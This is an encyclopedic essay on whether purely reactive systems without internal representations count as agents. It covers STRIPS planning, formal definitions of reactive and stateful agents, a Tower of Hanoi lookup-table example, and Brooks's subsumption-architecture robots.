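# Whether purely reactive systems without representations count as agents

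## The view that an agent acts on beliefs and plans

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is, roughly, a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. From the 1960s on, many researchers assumed that such a system needs an internal description of the world and decides what to do by reasoning over it. During the 1980s, some of their colleagues built robots and programs with little or no such description. These reactive systems went more or less directly from sensing to acting, and several did their jobs well. Whether they count as agents depends partly on how they work and partly on how "agent" is defined.

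Reactive systems challenge a view of action that is older than computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory holds that a movement is an intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. A woman acts when she walks to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside, but not when her eyelid twitches. Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991) describes how AI researchers adapted this view. Philosophers had held that an action differs from a twitch because the agent knows what he or she is doing, though not necessarily consciously. AI researchers turned this idea into a design in which the agent acts only after planning, and plans by drawing on a vast stock of mostly unconscious beliefs about its situation, the effects of possible actions and how desirable those effects would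 be.

### The loop of percept, action and environment

Every agent interacts with its environment in a loop. Its sensors deliver a percept, which is whatever they register at one moment. The system then takes an action that changes the environment, and the changed environment produces the next percept. A thermostat completes this loop when it registers 17 degrees, switches the heater on, and some minutes later registers 19.

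The rule that fixes which action the system takes is its policy. If *p* is the current percept and *m* is whatever the system has kept in memory, two functions describe everything that happens inside:

action = policy(*p*, *m*)

new memory = update(*p*, *m*)

In their survey *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) quote the roboticist Pattie Maes, who required any agent design to specify how sensor data and the current internal state determine the system's actions and its future internal state.

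Very different machines fit this scheme. In one, *m* is empty and the policy is a short table of responses. In another, *m* holds hundreds of sentences about rooms, doors and boxes, and the policy is a program that draws conclusions from them. Someone watching both for a few minutes might not know which was which. The dispute over reactive systems is about what *m* must contain, and how the policy must use it, for a machine to count as an agent.

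### Symbols, world models and plans

AI researchers used the word "symbol" to mean a physical pattern that a machine can store, compare and combine with other patterns. Newell and Simon gave the classic account in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. Symbols join into expressions, much as words join into sentences. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions and has processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.

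Designation alone is an easy requirement to meet. A wire whose voltage rises near a wall, making a robot turn, arguably meets it. The rest of the definition is much more demanding. A symbol can designate any expression, the machine can create and change expressions freely, expressions last until something changes or deletes them, and the machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of them. Kirsh captures the same feature more briefly by defining a symbolic representation as one that a system can combine and manipulate, and whose parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. The voltage on the wire has no parts to rearrange, whereas a machine that can write AT(B, b), for "box B is at place b", can also write AT(B, c) and AT(C, b), whether or not any box is in those places.

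Newell and Simon built a general claim on this definition, the physical symbol system hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They meant that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised further to show such intelligence. General intelligent action has the same scope as human action, so in any real situation the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out false, but a robot that wanders around a laboratory without symbols does not refute it, since nobody credits the robot with intelligence of human breadth. The hypothesis also implies nothing about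 the minimum a thing must have to be an agent.

The traditional view also uses the concepts of a world model and a plan. A world model is information inside a system that the system, or someone observing it, can use to predict the effects of actions. It is symbolic if it consists of expressions. A plan is a stored description of future actions that the system consults when it acts.

### How a STRIPS planner chooses actions

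*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes the best-known early program that used models and plans of this kind, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Its world model is a set of logical formulas, such as ATR(a), which means that the robot is at place a, and AT(B, b), which means that object B is at place b. The goal is also a formula. For each type of action, the designer writes an operator with a precondition (what must follow from the model before the operator applies), a delete list (formulas that may stop being true) and an add list (formulas that become true).

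| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(m, n): the robot goes from m to n | ATR(m) | ATR(m) | ATR(n) |
| push(u, m, n): the robot pushes u from m to n | ATR(m) and AT(u, m) | ATR(m), AT(u, m) | ATR(n), AT(u, n) |

To apply an operator, the program removes the formulas on the delete list and adds those on the add list. The result is a new model that describes the room as it would be after the action. The robot moves only later, when separate routines carry out the finished plan.

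Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note from the year before, worked through a small case. The robot is at a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. Leaving out some detours, the search goes like this:

1. A theorem prover tries to derive the goal from the model and fails. The program treats the incomplete proof as the "difference" between the present situation and the goal.
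2. It looks for operators whose add lists would let the proof continue. Pushing C away from c would help, but the precondition puts the robot at c, so getting there becomes a subgoal.
3. The operator goto(a, c) achieves the subgoal, and its own precondition, ATR(a), already holds. The program applies it and then applies push(C, c, y), with the destination y still open.
4. B has yet to reach k. For push(B, b, k) the robot must be at b. After the previous push it will be wherever it has left C, so the program sets y to b.

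The resulting plan is goto(a, c), push(C, c, b), push(B, b, k). The robot leaves C at b because it has to push B from there next, and the program could arrange this only by using a description of a situation that did not yet exist. The plan also depends heavily on what that description includes. No formula in the model forbids two objects from sharing a place, so the program lets the robot push C to the spot where B is standing, which might go wrong on a real floor.

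Most facts stay the same when a robot does something, and a logical system has to account for this. An earlier planner by the computer scientist Cordell Green needed special axioms to state what each action left unchanged (when the robot walks from y to z, object u stays at x), and the program might have to prove again after every step that a box had not moved. Researchers named this the frame problem. Fikes and Nilsson avoided it with the convention that a fact remains true unless an operator's delete list removes it or something it depends on. The convention saves much work, but it assumes that only the robot's own actions change anything while the plan runs.

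### The deliberative agent and its two difficulties

Wooldridge and Jennings gave the standard definition of a deliberative agent as one that contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and makes decisions, including how to act, through logical or at least pseudo-logical reasoning, based on pattern matching and symbol manipulation. Anyone who wants to build one faces two problems. The transduction problem is to translate the real world into an accurate and adequate symbolic description in time for the description to be useful. The representation/reasoning problem is to express information about complicated things and processes in symbols, and to get the system to reason with it in time for the results to be useful.

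Shakey, a mobile robot built by the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, ran into the transduction problem first. It used STRIPS for planning. According to *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), Shakey needed rooms that were bare apart from large blocks and wedges, with a different colour on each face so that the camera could pick out their edges. The walls had to be uniform and carefully lit, with dark baseboards against a lighter floor. Even so, Shakey and its successors operated "excruciatingly slowly", and spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning and acting. Experimenters sometimes had a "gremlin" secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours.

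Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was at the time building robots that did without such models, so he had a stake in the argument. He also conceded that twenty years on, no mobile robot, presumably including his own, had matched all of Shakey's performance in an ordinary environment. But he could point to a case from outside his laboratory. In the early 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a vehicle meant to follow a paved road by camera. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but the models were badly wrong. Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon then got their vehicles to drive by giving up the three-dimensional model, picking out the region of the image that was road, and steering to stay on it.

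The reasoning problem is more mathematical. First-order logic, the language of the STRIPS world model, is undecidable, which means that no procedure can determine in finitely many steps, for every formula, whether it is provable. Many other symbol-manipulating procedures do finish, but not in an acceptable time. Wooldridge and Jennings report that STRIPS itself proved ineffective on even moderately complex problems. Later planners were better, but David Chapman's theoretical results, published in 1987, indicated that even these would be unusable when time is short. Such results concern planning in general and don't establish how a planner will perform on a particular, well-behaved task. Still, Wooldridge and Jennings credit them, perhaps more than anything else, with leading some researchers to question the whole symbolic approach.

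The alternatives that followed, including Brooks's robots, are called reactive architectures. Wooldridge and Jennings define these as designs without a central symbolic world model or complex symbolic reasoning.

### The argument against counting reactive systems as agents

If to be an agent is to act on beliefs and plans, then a machine with neither is not an agent, however well it performs. Step by step, the argument is:

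1. An agent acts for goals.
2. Acting for a goal requires internal representations of the goal and of the world.
3. Purely reactive systems have no such representations.
4. Therefore purely reactive systems are not agents.

The conclusion follows only if "representation" means the same thing in (2) and (3). In a thin sense, a representation is any internal state that varies with some feature of the world and guides behaviour. Premise (3) then looks doubtful because, as Kirsh pointed out, Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals vary with things like real edges. If representations have to be symbolic, (3) is much easier to defend, but (2) becomes the far stronger claim that nothing can have a goal unless it has recombinable symbols to express it.

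People who apply the word "agent" to anything that senses and acts reject (1). Those who think a goal can lie in a system's structure or way of life, without an inner state that represents it, reject (2). Vera and Simon (1993) reject (3) in *Situated Action* because they hold that the supposedly non-symbolic systems are fully symbolic. Philosophers who read the standard theory as an account of all agency, and who take beliefs and desires to be representations, can accept every premise and the conclusion.

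Some positions are harder to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder reading of the standard theory, in which the theory covers only intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. Barandiaran and colleagues, whom the encyclopedia cites, ascribe one of these simpler kinds to bacteria, whose goal is only to continue existing. Their account denies (2), but it does not make the robots agents, because it requires an agent to maintain itself by metabolism, which no artificial system yet does. A historical review that borrows the title of Brooks's best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply to critics who thought he had rejected all representation. He wrote that he rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine but allowed partial models of the world. He therefore opposes (2), and any robot of his that holds such a partial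 model falls outside (3).

Much of the original dispute was about intelligence and good engineering, so reading it as a dispute about the definition of agency is partly a reconstruction. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about intelligent action. Vera and Simon say their central question is the role of symbol systems in intelligence, and Kirsh asked how far a creature can get without concepts. Brooks was arguing about which designs cope with a changing world. He found "agent" an awkward label, because some researchers used it for a whole creature and others for components inside one, and he settled on "robots". The reconstruction has some basis in the period, since Wooldridge and Jennings called Brooks a critic of "the symbolic AI notion of agency" in 1995. But evidence that a robot is quick or robust bears mainly on whether symbolic models are worth building. It counts against premise (2)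 only for someone who already grants that the robot is acting for a goal.

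## What "purely reactive" means

The third premise of the argument is that purely reactive systems have no internal representation of a goal or of the world. Whether this is true depends on which systems count as purely reactive. Researchers have used "reactive" for at least four properties: having no memory of past percepts, having no central symbolic model, not looking ahead, and responding fast. A thermostat has all four, but many other systems have only one or two.

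### Four properties under one word

Lack of memory is the property that textbooks define exactly. In a later textbook chapter, Wooldridge writes that purely reactive agents decide "with no reference at all to the past". Such a system does the same thing whenever it receives the same percept.

Wooldridge and Jennings's definition of reactive architectures rules out a central symbolic model but allows memory. Brooks's robots meet it even though they consist of finite state machines, which carry a little information from one moment to the next.

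Other writers use "reactive" to mean that a system does not look ahead. According to *Modularity and Design in Reactive Intelligence*, a system that uses "reactive planning" chooses only its next action, based on the current context, rather than a whole sequence of steps. The context can include the system's internal state, so memory is again allowed. The system may even store "reactive plans", structures that determine what to do in a given context.

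"Reactive" can also refer to how quickly a system responds. *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes a reactive system as one that must constantly monitor a complex, changing environment and react to it instantly. Wooldridge and Jennings similarly use "reactivity" to mean perceiving the environment and responding to changes in good time. They list it among the properties a system needs to be an agent even in a weak sense, so being reactive in this sense is no reason to deny that a system is an agent.

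A system can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose someone modified STRIPS so that at every step it built a new model from a camera image of the whole room, planned all the way to its goal, carried out the first action and then erased everything. It would have a symbolic model, look ahead and be very slow, but it would be purely reactive in the strict sense because its action would depend only on the current percept. A robot that alternates between turning left and right when it bumps into walls has no symbolic model or lookahead and may be very quick, but it isn't purely reactive in that sense because it needs a switch to record which way it last turned.

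The forgetful planner is a problem for the third premise. The strict definition covers only how a system's actions depend on its percepts, not what happens in between. A system can satisfy it and still contain many representations, at least for the fraction of a second it takes to choose an action. Defending the premise requires adding that the system gets from percept to action without a symbolic model, which most participants in the dispute probably assumed.

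### The formal definitions

Genesereth and Nilsson's textbook *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987) distinguished "tropistic" agents, which act on their current percept alone, from "hysteretic" agents, which also use an internal state. The names come from tropism, the way a plant bends towards light, and hysteresis, the dependence of a thing's present state on its history. Wooldridge based his definitions on the chapter that draws this distinction.

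Let *S* be the set of possible states of the environment, *P* the set of percepts, *A* the set of actions and *I* the set of internal states. A function *see*: *S* → *P* describes the sensors. *P*\* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts.

| Kind of agent | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Purely reactive, or tropistic | *action*: *P* → *A* |
| Standard (uses the whole history) | *action*: *P*\* → *A* |
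| With state, or hysteretic | *next*: *I* × *P* → *I*, then *action*: *I* → *A* |

The row for agents with state follows Wooldridge, whose agent updates its internal state and then chooses its action from the new state. The action could instead depend on the old state and the percept together, as in the policy(*p*, *m*) of the basic loop, but this makes no real difference because the update can copy the percept into the state.

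Wooldridge first defines purely reactive agents as functions from environment states (*S*) to actions (*A*), before he has introduced perception. Lecture slides by Patrick MacAlpine use percepts (*P*) instead of *S*. This is safer, because a function on *S* presupposes that the system can tell all states of the environment apart, and few systems can. Wooldridge's example is a thermostat in a world with just two facts, whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister. That world has four states, but the thermostat has only two percepts, so it responds the same way whoever is Prime Minister. That is harmless for a thermostat, but it becomes a problem when two states that look the same call for different actions.

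A standard agent can imitate a purely reactive one by ignoring every percept except the last. It can imitate an agent with state by starting from that agent's initial state, running the whole history through *next*, and applying *action* to the result. An agent with state can also imitate any standard agent by using its internal state to record everything it has perceived. Wooldridge concludes that standard agents and agents with state have identical expressive power.

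That conclusion holds only if the record can grow without limit. No machine with a fixed amount of memory can report forever whether it has received more red signals than green ones. Later work therefore distinguishes grades of memory. *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) separately defines policies with no memory, with finite memory, and with finite memory plus a stack, a pile of symbols that can grow but whose top symbol is the only one the controller can read. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023), a controller's action depends on its memory state and the current state of the environment, and a policy is memoryless when it has exactly one memory state. By this definition, a purely reactive system has the lowest grade of memory, and the next grade has two memory states, or one bit.

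A purely reactive system cannot imitate everything that a system with one bit of memory can do. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (2017) contains an example in which a controller has to alternate between outputs A and B while its observation never changes. A purely reactive system has one action for that observation, so it outputs only A or only B. A system with one bit of memory can alternate by flipping the bit at every step.

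Whether a purely reactive system can do a given task thus depends heavily on its sensors. *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (2025) states the exact condition: some successful assignment of actions to environment states must give the same action to any two states with the same sensor reading. The least informative sensor that meets this condition tells the system only which action to take. Such a sensor might be very hard to build, and it could end up doing much of the computation that a planner does internally.

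*Integration and Action in Perception/Action Systems with Access to Non-Local-Space Information* (Wasson and Martin, 1996) gives an example of a percept that carries too little information. A person who sits down in an easy chair first lines up with it and then turns round. The chair is out of view at the moment of sitting, so nothing in a purely reactive system's percept would make it sit. At a desk, the sight of the computer monitor could serve as the cue, since the chair is normally behind anyone who faces the screen, but desk chairs have wheels and the chair may have moved. People who rely on what they can see have the same difficulty. Vera and Simon report that the psychologist Jill Larkin recorded 100 errors in coffee making, 70 of which occurred because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full.

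The definition also depends on what counts as part of the percept. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) cites programs that played Atari video games with "reactive" policies, although each observation consisted of the four most recent screen frames. Three of those frames are from the past, and the policy is memoryless only because something outside it stores them and supplies them as input.

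The other line separates the system from its environment. *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (2015) shows how to turn a policy with memory into a purely reactive one. The method treats the memory as part of the environment, lets the system observe it, and adds writing to memory to the list of actions. The system then alternates between writing and acting, and behaves in the original environment as it did before. Whether a robot that leaves itself notes on a pad is purely reactive or has memory therefore depends on whether the pad counts as part of the world or part of the robot. This is awkward for someone who thinks that memory distinguishes an agent from a mere mechanism, because the definitions don't determine which of the two the pad belongs to.

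### Two ways to solve the Tower of Hanoi

Vera and Simon work through the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that seems well suited to planning. It has three pegs, A, B and C, and a set of disks of different sizes, which start stacked on A with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the whole stack to C one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one.

Their first method is a recursive one. To move a pile from A to C, move everything except the largest disk to B, move the largest disk to C, and then move the rest from B to C. The first and last of these stages are smaller versions of the same puzzle. The system keeps its unfinished goals on a stack and always works on the top one. With three disks (small, medium and large) it goes like this:

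1. The stack holds a single goal, to move all three disks from A to C.
2. The system replaces it with three: move the upper two disks from A to B, move the large disk from A to C, move the two disks from B to C.
3. The top goal is still not a single legal move, so the system replaces it with small to C, medium to B, small to B. The stack now holds five items.
4. The system carries out those three moves and then moves the large disk to C.
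5. It breaks up the last goal into small to A, medium to C, small to C, and carries these out.

That makes seven moves, the minimum. At no point does the system need to see the pegs, and Vera and Simon note that it could simply announce its moves. (The rules that they print include a test of whether a disk is free to move, which sits oddly with this. The recursion doesn't need the test, because the order of the stages guarantees that each disk is free when its turn comes.)

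Suppose that after the third move, when the large disk is on A and the other two are on B, the experimenter moves the small disk to C. The next item on the stack is "large to C", which would put the large disk on top of the small one. The system doesn't observe the disks, and nothing in the stack could reveal the problem, so it is, as Vera and Simon put it, in "deep and incurable trouble".

Their other method, the perceptual strategy, uses seven rules and no stack. The system finds the largest disk that is not yet on the goal peg and moves it there if the move is legal. If not, it finds the largest disk in the way, either on top of the disk it wants to move or on the peg where that disk should go. It then sets a new goal of moving the obstructing disk to the remaining peg, and repeats this until it reaches a disk it can move.

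At the start, the goal is to move the large disk to C. The medium disk is in the way, so the goal becomes moving the medium disk to B. The small disk blocks that move, so the goal becomes moving the small disk to C, which the system does. It then examines the pegs again and starts over from the largest misplaced disk. If the experimenter moves the small disk to C after the third move, the system detects that the small disk is blocking the large one and moves it back to B. The system then finishes with one extra move in total. It can also start from any legal arrangement, or stop halfway and resume later.

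The perceptual strategy has no stack, but it stores one current goal, which each new goal overwrites. Whether it is purely reactive depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one application of a rule, the strategy is not purely reactive, because the pegs look the same while the system considers the large, medium and small disks in turn, and only the stored goal determines which rule applies next. If a step is one move of a disk, the goal is more like temporary working memory. The system deletes it after the move, and in undisturbed play each move depends only on where the disks are.

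Vera and Simon used the example to show that a symbolic system can act in the way advocates of situated action recommended. They also report that beginners often use some variant of the perceptual strategy and shift towards the recursive one as they improve. Many people also number the disks from the smallest up and learn a rhythm, 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4, that tells them which disk to move next. This method is far from purely reactive, because the choice of disk depends on the person's place in the sequence and not on the state of the pegs, and people can easily lose their place if interrupted.

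### From rules to a table

Even the temporary goal can go. Each of the three disks can be on any of three pegs, and the size rule fixes their order on a peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 legal arrangements. One can work out the perceptual strategy's move for each of them in advance and store only the answers. With C as the goal peg, the result is this:

| Large disk, medium disk | Small disk on A | Small disk on B | Small disk on C |
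|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | small to C | small to C | medium to B |
| A, B | small to B | large to C | small to B |
| A, C | medium to B | small to A | small to A |
| B, A | large to C | small to A | small to A |
| B, B | small to C | small to C | medium to A |
| B, C | small to B | medium to A | small to B |
| C, A | small to B | medium to C | small to B |
| C, B | medium to C | small to A | small to A |
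| C, C | small to C | small to C | stop |

A system that follows this table is purely reactive by any standard. It identifies the arrangement, looks up the entry and makes the move. From the usual start, with all three disks on A, it makes the same seven moves as the recursive method: small to C, medium to B, small to B, large to C, small to A, medium to C, small to C. Those moves pass through eight of the 27 arrangements. The other 19 entries cover unusual starts and cases where an experimenter moves the disks partway through. No arrangement is more than seven moves from the goal.

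Wooldridge calls two agents behaviourally equivalent with respect to an environment if they have exactly the same possible histories in it. If each disk move counts as a step and nobody interferes with the disks while the rules are running, the table and the perceptual strategy are equivalent in this sense. So is a planner that searches for the shortest solution from scratch before every move. The planner looks ahead, the perceptual strategy reasons backwards from obstacles, and the table does neither. If the planner is an agent and the table is a mere mechanism, the difference must lie in something other than how they move the disks.

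The table contains only eight different entries: seven moves and "stop". By the condition on sensors described above, a sensor with eight readings would therefore be enough, as long as it sorted the 27 arrangements correctly. The system behind the sensor could be trivial, since all the difficulty would lie in the sensor. Similarly, the perceptual strategy depends on being able to pick out "the largest disk not yet on the goal peg" at a glance.

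With *n* disks there are 3ⁿ arrangements. Ten disks need 59,049 entries and twenty need about 3.5 billion, while the perceptual strategy still has seven rules. Berry's *Hybrid and Behavior-Based Control*, a set of lecture slides on mobile robots, lists three drawbacks of compiling plans into rules that a robot looks up. The state space is large, the world must stay the same, and so must the goals. People disagree about how much the size of the state space counts against reactive systems in general.

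### When the table needs memory

Suppose a person says either "B" or "C" before the system starts, to name the peg where the pile should end up, and then says nothing more. From then on, the percept is just the arrangement of the disks. All three disks start on A in both cases, and the table has one entry for that arrangement. Every later move comes from the same table, so the system makes identical moves in both cases and fails in at least one. Enlarging the table doesn't help, because the percept doesn't include which peg the person named.

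The system can get round this if the person speaks exactly when it makes its first move. The word is then part of that percept, and the table can have separate entries for "all on A, heard B" and "all on A, heard C", so the system moves the small disk to B or to C accordingly. The shortest solutions for the two targets have no arrangement in common after the start. The disks therefore store the word, like the notes on the robot's pad, and the rest of the table can depend on their arrangement alone.

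But the pegs store the instruction unreliably. If the person says "C", the system moves the small disk to C. If the experimenter then shifts that disk to B, the pegs look exactly as they would if the person had said "B", so the system continues from there and builds the whole tower on B instead of C.

One bit of internal memory solves the problem. The system sets the bit when it hears the word and doesn't change it afterwards, and it has two tables of 27 entries, one for each value of the bit. It can then recover from any disturbance, as before. *Learning from Scarce Experience* describes a similar case in which a simulated cart picks up its load at one end of a track, and the best controller needs exactly one bit. When a program learned to control the cart, purely reactive policies improved faster than policies with memory but levelled off at a much lower score, and more than two memory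 states brought no further benefit. A robot at a T-junction, an example from Wasson and Martin, has the same problem if its destination is out of sight, since both corridors may look alike and it can only tell which way to turn from its route.

In the Tower of Hanoi example, the bit varies with what the person said and guides every later move, so it represents the goal in the thin sense. The single table for peg C contains no such state. Its goal is evident only from its entries, which lead to C from all 27 arrangements.

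## Behaviour-based robots

Brooks began building mobile robots at MIT in late 1984, and his laboratory produced the best-known reactive systems of the period. The robots avoided people, wandered around offices and, in one case, collected drink cans, all without a symbolic model of their surroundings. Brooks used them to argue that a machine can have purposes without storing them and can act coherently without a central controller. These claims bear more directly on agency than the robots' performance does, but judging them requires some knowledge of how the robots worked.

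### Dividing a robot by activity

In the mid-1980s, as Gat recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the dominant view in AI was that a mobile robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. This divides the robot by function. The sensing system turns sensor readings into a world model, the planning system uses the model to make a plan, and the execution system carries out the plan by moving the wheels.

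*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) points out that when a control system is divided by function, the designer has to build some version of every part before the robot can do anything, and a later change to one part may force changes in its neighbours. Brooks instead divided the control system by activity into layers, each running all the way from sensors to motors. One layer keeps the robot from hitting things, and another makes it wander. The designer builds and debugs the lowest layer, never alters it again, and adds the next layer on top. Because a higher layer can take over (or "subsume") the role of a lower one, Brooks named the design the subsumption architecture.

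Brooks planned eight levels of competence, numbered from 0. The lowest three were avoiding contact with objects, wandering without hitting anything, and heading for distant places that look reachable. Higher levels included building maps and planning routes (level 3), reasoning about identifiable objects (level 5) and carrying out plans to change the world (level 6). In the 1986 paper, he called map making crucially important and required the robot to model the world in three dimensions. By 1991 he was advocating "no reasoning systems, no manipulable representations, no symbols". Someone could therefore accept the layered architecture without the later doctrine, and expect the upper layers to plan.

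The doctrine's slogan was that the world is its own best model. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that the world is always exactly up to date and contains every detail there is to know, so the challenge is to sense it in the right way and often enough. Shakey's stored description of a room became false as soon as someone moved a block, whereas a robot that measures the distance to the block again every second has no such description to correct.

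### How Allen worked

The first robot, Allen, was about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres high. A ring of twelve sonars around its body measured distance by timing echoes, and the robot took a reading from all twelve every second. A separate machine did most of the computing and communicated with the robot by radio.

Each of Allen's layers is a network of small modules. A module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a few states and switches between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. It can also store a few values. Eight states were enough for every module that Brooks had written by 1986. The modules send messages to each other along fixed wires, and each input holds only the latest message. If a new one arrives before the module has read the old one, the old one is lost, which happened quite often. There is no shared memory, and no module directs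 the rest. (Whether the messages amount to representations is a separate dispute.)

The lowest layer, which avoids obstacles, works like this:

1. The Sonar module filters out invalid readings and produces a map of obstacles, giving their directions and distances from the robot.
2. The Collide module checks this map for anything dead ahead. If it finds something, it sends a halt message, which stops the robot if it is rolling forward and otherwise has no effect.
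3. The Feelforce module treats every obstacle as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes.
4. The Runaway module sends a command to move in the direction of the total push if that push is strong enough.
5. The Turn module rotates the robot and passes the command to the Forward module, which drives it. Until the movement is over, Turn ignores new commands.

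Suppose one obstacle is one metre to the left and another is two metres ahead. The near one pushes the robot to the right with a force of, say, 1 unit. The other is twice as far away, so it pushes the robot backwards with a force of ¼ unit. The total is a push of about 1.03 units to the right and slightly backwards, and Allen moves in that direction.

With only this layer running, Allen went to an open space and stayed there until somebody approached. The second layer made it wander. About every ten seconds, the layer's Wander module generated a new heading, which the Avoid module treated as one more force. If the heading in the same example is straight ahead with a strength of 1¼ units, the backward push reduces the forward force to 1 unit. The push to the right is also 1 unit, so the robot sets off 45 degrees to the right of its intended heading and passes the nearer obstacle at a distance.

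The third layer made Allen explore. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, the Whenlook module started a search for a corridor of free space. Brooks had intended to use cameras for this, but the vision program wasn't ready, so he substituted a sonar search, which usually picked the most distant point in the room. The Pathplan module received the result as an angle to turn and a distance to travel, and sent headings to Avoid. The Integrate module added up the movements the wheels had actually made, and Pathplan used the total to work out how far the robot still had to go.

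The layers interact through suppression and inhibition. In suppression, a wire from a higher layer joins the input of a lower module and replaces the usual messages with its own for a set time. Pathplan's headings suppress Wander's in this way, and Avoid's commands suppress Runaway's at the input to Turn. In inhibition, the wire joins a module's output and blocks its messages without replacing them. Whenlook inhibits wandering so that the robot stays put while it searches for a corridor.

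In the 1986 version, the designer set a fixed and often long blocking time for each of these connections. Later robots used a blocking time of two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If the higher layer broke down, the lower layer took over again almost at once.

A higher layer never switches off an entire lower layer. While Allen heads for a distant corner, Collide can still halt it and Feelforce still pushes it away from people. Allen may therefore stray from the direction Pathplan set, and Pathplan then has to correct the error using the record of movements.

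An earlier memo, also titled *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985), showed the system controlling only a simulated robot. By 1986 all three layers had run both in simulation and on Allen, with the sonar search used in place of vision. The simulated robot made random errors of up to five per cent in every turn and forward movement, but still followed two corridors roughly to their ends and went round an obstacle on the way. The physical robot spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room, where two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. It hit nothing, although Brooks admitted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

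A sonar error sometimes led Allen to choose a target behind a wall. As the robot approached, the attraction of the target and the push from the wall nearly cancelled out, and it stopped. No module could diagnose the problem, but Whenlook responded to idleness whatever the cause, so after a few seconds it started a new search and the robot went elsewhere.

### Tom and Jerry, Herbert and Genghis

Tom and Jerry were two identical toy cars, built to show how little computation the architecture needed. Each had four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was within a certain distance. The entire three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. The top layer steered the car toward moving objects, while the bottom layer stopped it when anything was too close in front. Together they made the car follow a moving object at a short distance, though neither layer contained an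 instruction to keep a distance.

By 1987, when he finished *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks had run at most three layers on a physical robot and six in simulation. He was planning a robot called Herbert with about fourteen layers. Herbert was to wander the laboratory's offices, take empty drink cans from desks and bring them back to its starting point.

Jonathan Connell programmed Herbert for his doctoral thesis. He reports in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989) that the final version had more than 40 independent behaviours spread over 24 processors. The robot located cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm, and found its way home with a compass and proximity sensors. According to Brooks, it found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours, but did the whole job from start to finish once.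 The main obstacle was that the chips worked loose in their sockets, on average at least every 15 minutes. One complete run shows that the design could do the task, but is weak evidence of its reliability.

Herbert's behaviours coordinated through the robot's surroundings and its own body rather than by sending each other messages. Each behaviour received input from sensors, and a network with fixed priorities determined which one controlled the motors. The can finder drove Herbert until its arm was in front of a can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract with it as if the robot had found the can itself.

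Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram, had more layers, with eight in total. The first let it stand up, and the second let it walk without any sensing. Later layers used force sensors to adapt its steps to rough ground and lift its legs over obstacles, an inclinometer (a tilt sensor) to turn that adaptation off when it was unhelpful, and whiskers to raise its feet in time for obstacles. The last two made it walk only when its heat sensors detected a person, and then follow that person. No part of the network held a model of the robot's posture, or even of a single leg.

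In 1990, Brooks still listed getting more than a dozen behaviours to cooperate productively as an open problem. The robot Herbert had over three times as many, but they cooperated only as far as its surroundings allowed.

### Creatures, purposes and Simon's ant

Brooks called the machines he wanted to build "Creatures", and in *Intelligence without Representation* he set four requirements for them. A Creature must respond appropriately and promptly to changes in its environment. It must be robust, so that small changes in the world reduce its abilities gradually rather than causing collapse. It must maintain several goals and switch between them as circumstances change. It should also do something in the world, or have "some purpose in being".

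The paper's abstract describes his robots as Creatures that operate without supervision in ordinary offices. They met the first requirement best. They fell well short of his 1986 goal of building robots that could survive for days, weeks or months without human help. Allen depended on a separate computer, and Herbert worked only while its chips stayed in their sockets.

Only the requirement about purpose concerns agency. Brooks held that a Creature's purposes are implicit in its layers. Allen contains no statement that it should avoid people, but its lowest layer reliably keeps it away from them. Whether such an implicit goal is enough for agency is a separate question, but Brooks's description isn't entirely accurate even for Allen. In the explore layer, Pathplan receives an angle and a distance, compares them with the movement so far, and stops when the difference is small. These two numbers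 represent the robot's destination. They are not symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, but they make at least one of Allen's goals explicit.

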